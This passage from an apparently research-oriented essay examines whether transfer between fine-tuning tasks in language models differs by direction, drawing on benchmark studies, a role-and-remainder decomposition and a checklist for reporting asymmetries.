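If every pair were symmetric, chance would make only one or two pairs per row look asymmetric. The cancer condition had about a tenth as many test questions, so finding no opposite signs there is weak evidence that they don't occur.

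The bootstrap checks for asymmetry by testing the difference between the A-to-B and B-to-A entries within each pair. The correlations between these entries, which were between 0.26 and 0.30, are not enough to show asymmetry. The correlation would be 1 in a perfectly symmetric matrix, but measurement error alone would lower it. Shuffling the matrix entries would be a simpler test, but it makes the paired entries unrelated, so their correlation is close to 0. Comparing the measured correlations with those from shuffled matrices can show that the real matrix is more symmetric than noise, but not that it departs from symmetry.

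Some pairs may be asymmetric because the model scored near the maximum on one of the tasks. On Qwen3-32B, eight of the 14 asymmetric pairs include a task with a fixed answer, such as multiple choice or matching terms to definitions. No training task had a centred effect of more than 0.7 points on any fixed-answer task, and the model was close to the maximum score on the matching task. But the other six are all the possible pairs among the four tasks with written answers, and on those tasks the model scored far below the maximum.

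The number of opposite-sign pairs depends partly on the centring. Critiques had a centred effect of −2.37 points on causal explanations, while causal explanations had an effect of +3.11 on critiques. The average task raised accuracy on causal explanations by 2.40 points, so without centring the effect of critiques is about zero and the pair no longer has opposite signs. The other two opposite-sign pairs on Qwen3-32B still have opposite signs without it.

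Siboni and Rostami also point out that mixtures with fewer tasks contain more examples of each, so the study doesn't separate the effect of the choice of task from that of the number of examples. An automatic rule scored the written answers by their similarity to GPT-5-mini's answers, and no person checked the quality of the written answers. Still, the same pair of tasks had the largest asymmetry in all three conditions. On Qwen3-32B, multi-hop questions had an effect of +10.71 points on causal explanations, compared with +2.55 in the other direction.

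### Donors and recipients

An asymmetry may come from one metric rather than from the relationship between the two. Some scores rise after almost any training, as the early-answering score did in the faithfulness experiments. In every comparison, transfer to such a metric will look stronger than transfer from it.

In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on four benchmarks, one at a time, in each of 11 languages. ARC-Challenge tests science reasoning, HellaSwag tests common sense, Global-MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. For each pair of benchmarks, the table shows the average change in points in each direction when training and testing used the same language.

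| Pair | Change in the second after training on the first | Change in the first after training on the second |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA and Global-MMLU | +2.71 | −0.14 |
| ARC-Challenge and Global-MMLU | +3.09 | +0.14 |
| HellaSwag and Global-MMLU | +2.55 | +0.09 |
| TruthfulQA and HellaSwag | +1.24 | −0.15 |
| TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge | −0.43 | −0.01 |
| HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge | +0.36 | +0.24 |

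Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe TruthfulQA as the strongest donor and Global-MMLU as the strongest recipient. Training on TruthfulQA raised Global-MMLU scores by 2.71 points, while training on Global-MMLU slightly lowered TruthfulQA scores. The gain probably has little to do with truthfulness, because training on science questions or common sense raised Global-MMLU scores by about as much. Without those comparisons, the first two results could be mistaken for evidence that truthfulness is a broad property that also improves knowledge.

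The training also differed between benchmarks. For TruthfulQA, the models learned to predict every word of the question and answer, while for the other three they learned to predict only the answer option. Dymkiewicz and colleagues say this may partly explain why TruthfulQA is a strong donor. Global-MMLU had 193 training examples per language, compared with 270 for the others. Training on it in one language raised Global-MMLU scores in the other languages by only 0.69 points on average, about a quarter of the gain from training on a different benchmark in the same language. Global-MMLU may look like a poor donor because the models learned very little from this training.

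Across these same-language transfers, the choice of scored benchmark accounted for 49% of the variation, and the choice of training benchmark for only 2%. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. In a smaller experiment, raising the rank from 8 to 128 increased the average gain from 0.49 to 0.92 points, but it also increased the share of scores that fell by at least a point from 3.8% to 18.8%. Training all the weights instead gave almost the same average gain, but the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect in only about 67% of cases, so the sign of a single small entry is not very reliable.

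*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) offers a way to separate general roles from special relationships. The study concerns models that predict brain responses to images, but its method works for any transfer matrix. It splits the difference between two directions into

(A to B) − (B to A) = role of A − role of B + remainder for the pair

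Across the whole matrix, a metric with a high role transfers more to the other metrics than they transfer to it. The role is separate from the overall level of transfer. In one of the study's conditions, the VGG and MobileNet families of image-recognition networks had similar overall levels of transfer but opposite roles.

A least-squares fit of this equation to the table from Dymkiewicz and colleagues attributes about 95% of the squared differences to general roles, mostly because Global-MMLU gains from all the others. That is far above the roughly 50% that general roles would explain in random data with only four benchmarks. For the Qwen3-32B results on motor control, general roles explain only about 20%, partly because Siboni and Rostami's centring had already removed any tendency of a task to gain from all the others. What remains in their data is mostly specific to pairs, so it is better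 evidence about how two tasks are related.

### How to report an asymmetry

A researcher who wants to claim that transfer differs by direction should report:

1. **The full transfer matrix**, with own gains and starting scores. Readers can then see whether one metric rises after almost any training, and whether a score was near its ceiling.
2. **Dose curves for both directions**, plotted against own gain and against distance from the starting model.
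3. **Several training runs with different random seeds for each target.** If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs in each direction give a 95% interval of about ±4.5 points on the difference. Ten runs narrow it to about ±1.9. Many of the effects in the faithfulness experiments were only two or three points.
4. **An interval on the difference between the two directions.** Separate intervals can mislead. On Qwen3-32B, Siboni and Rostami estimated the effect of multi-hop questions on multiple-choice questions with several correct answers at +0.69 points, with an interval from +0.41 to +0.97. The reverse effect was −0.09, with an interval from −1.55 to +1.37. This looks like transfer in one direction only, but the interval on the difference runs from −0.72 to +2.25 and includes zero.
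5. **The normalization**, alongside the raw changes. If one direction is stronger per point of own gain and the other is stronger as a share of the direct gain, the report should give both results and leave open which metric is broader.
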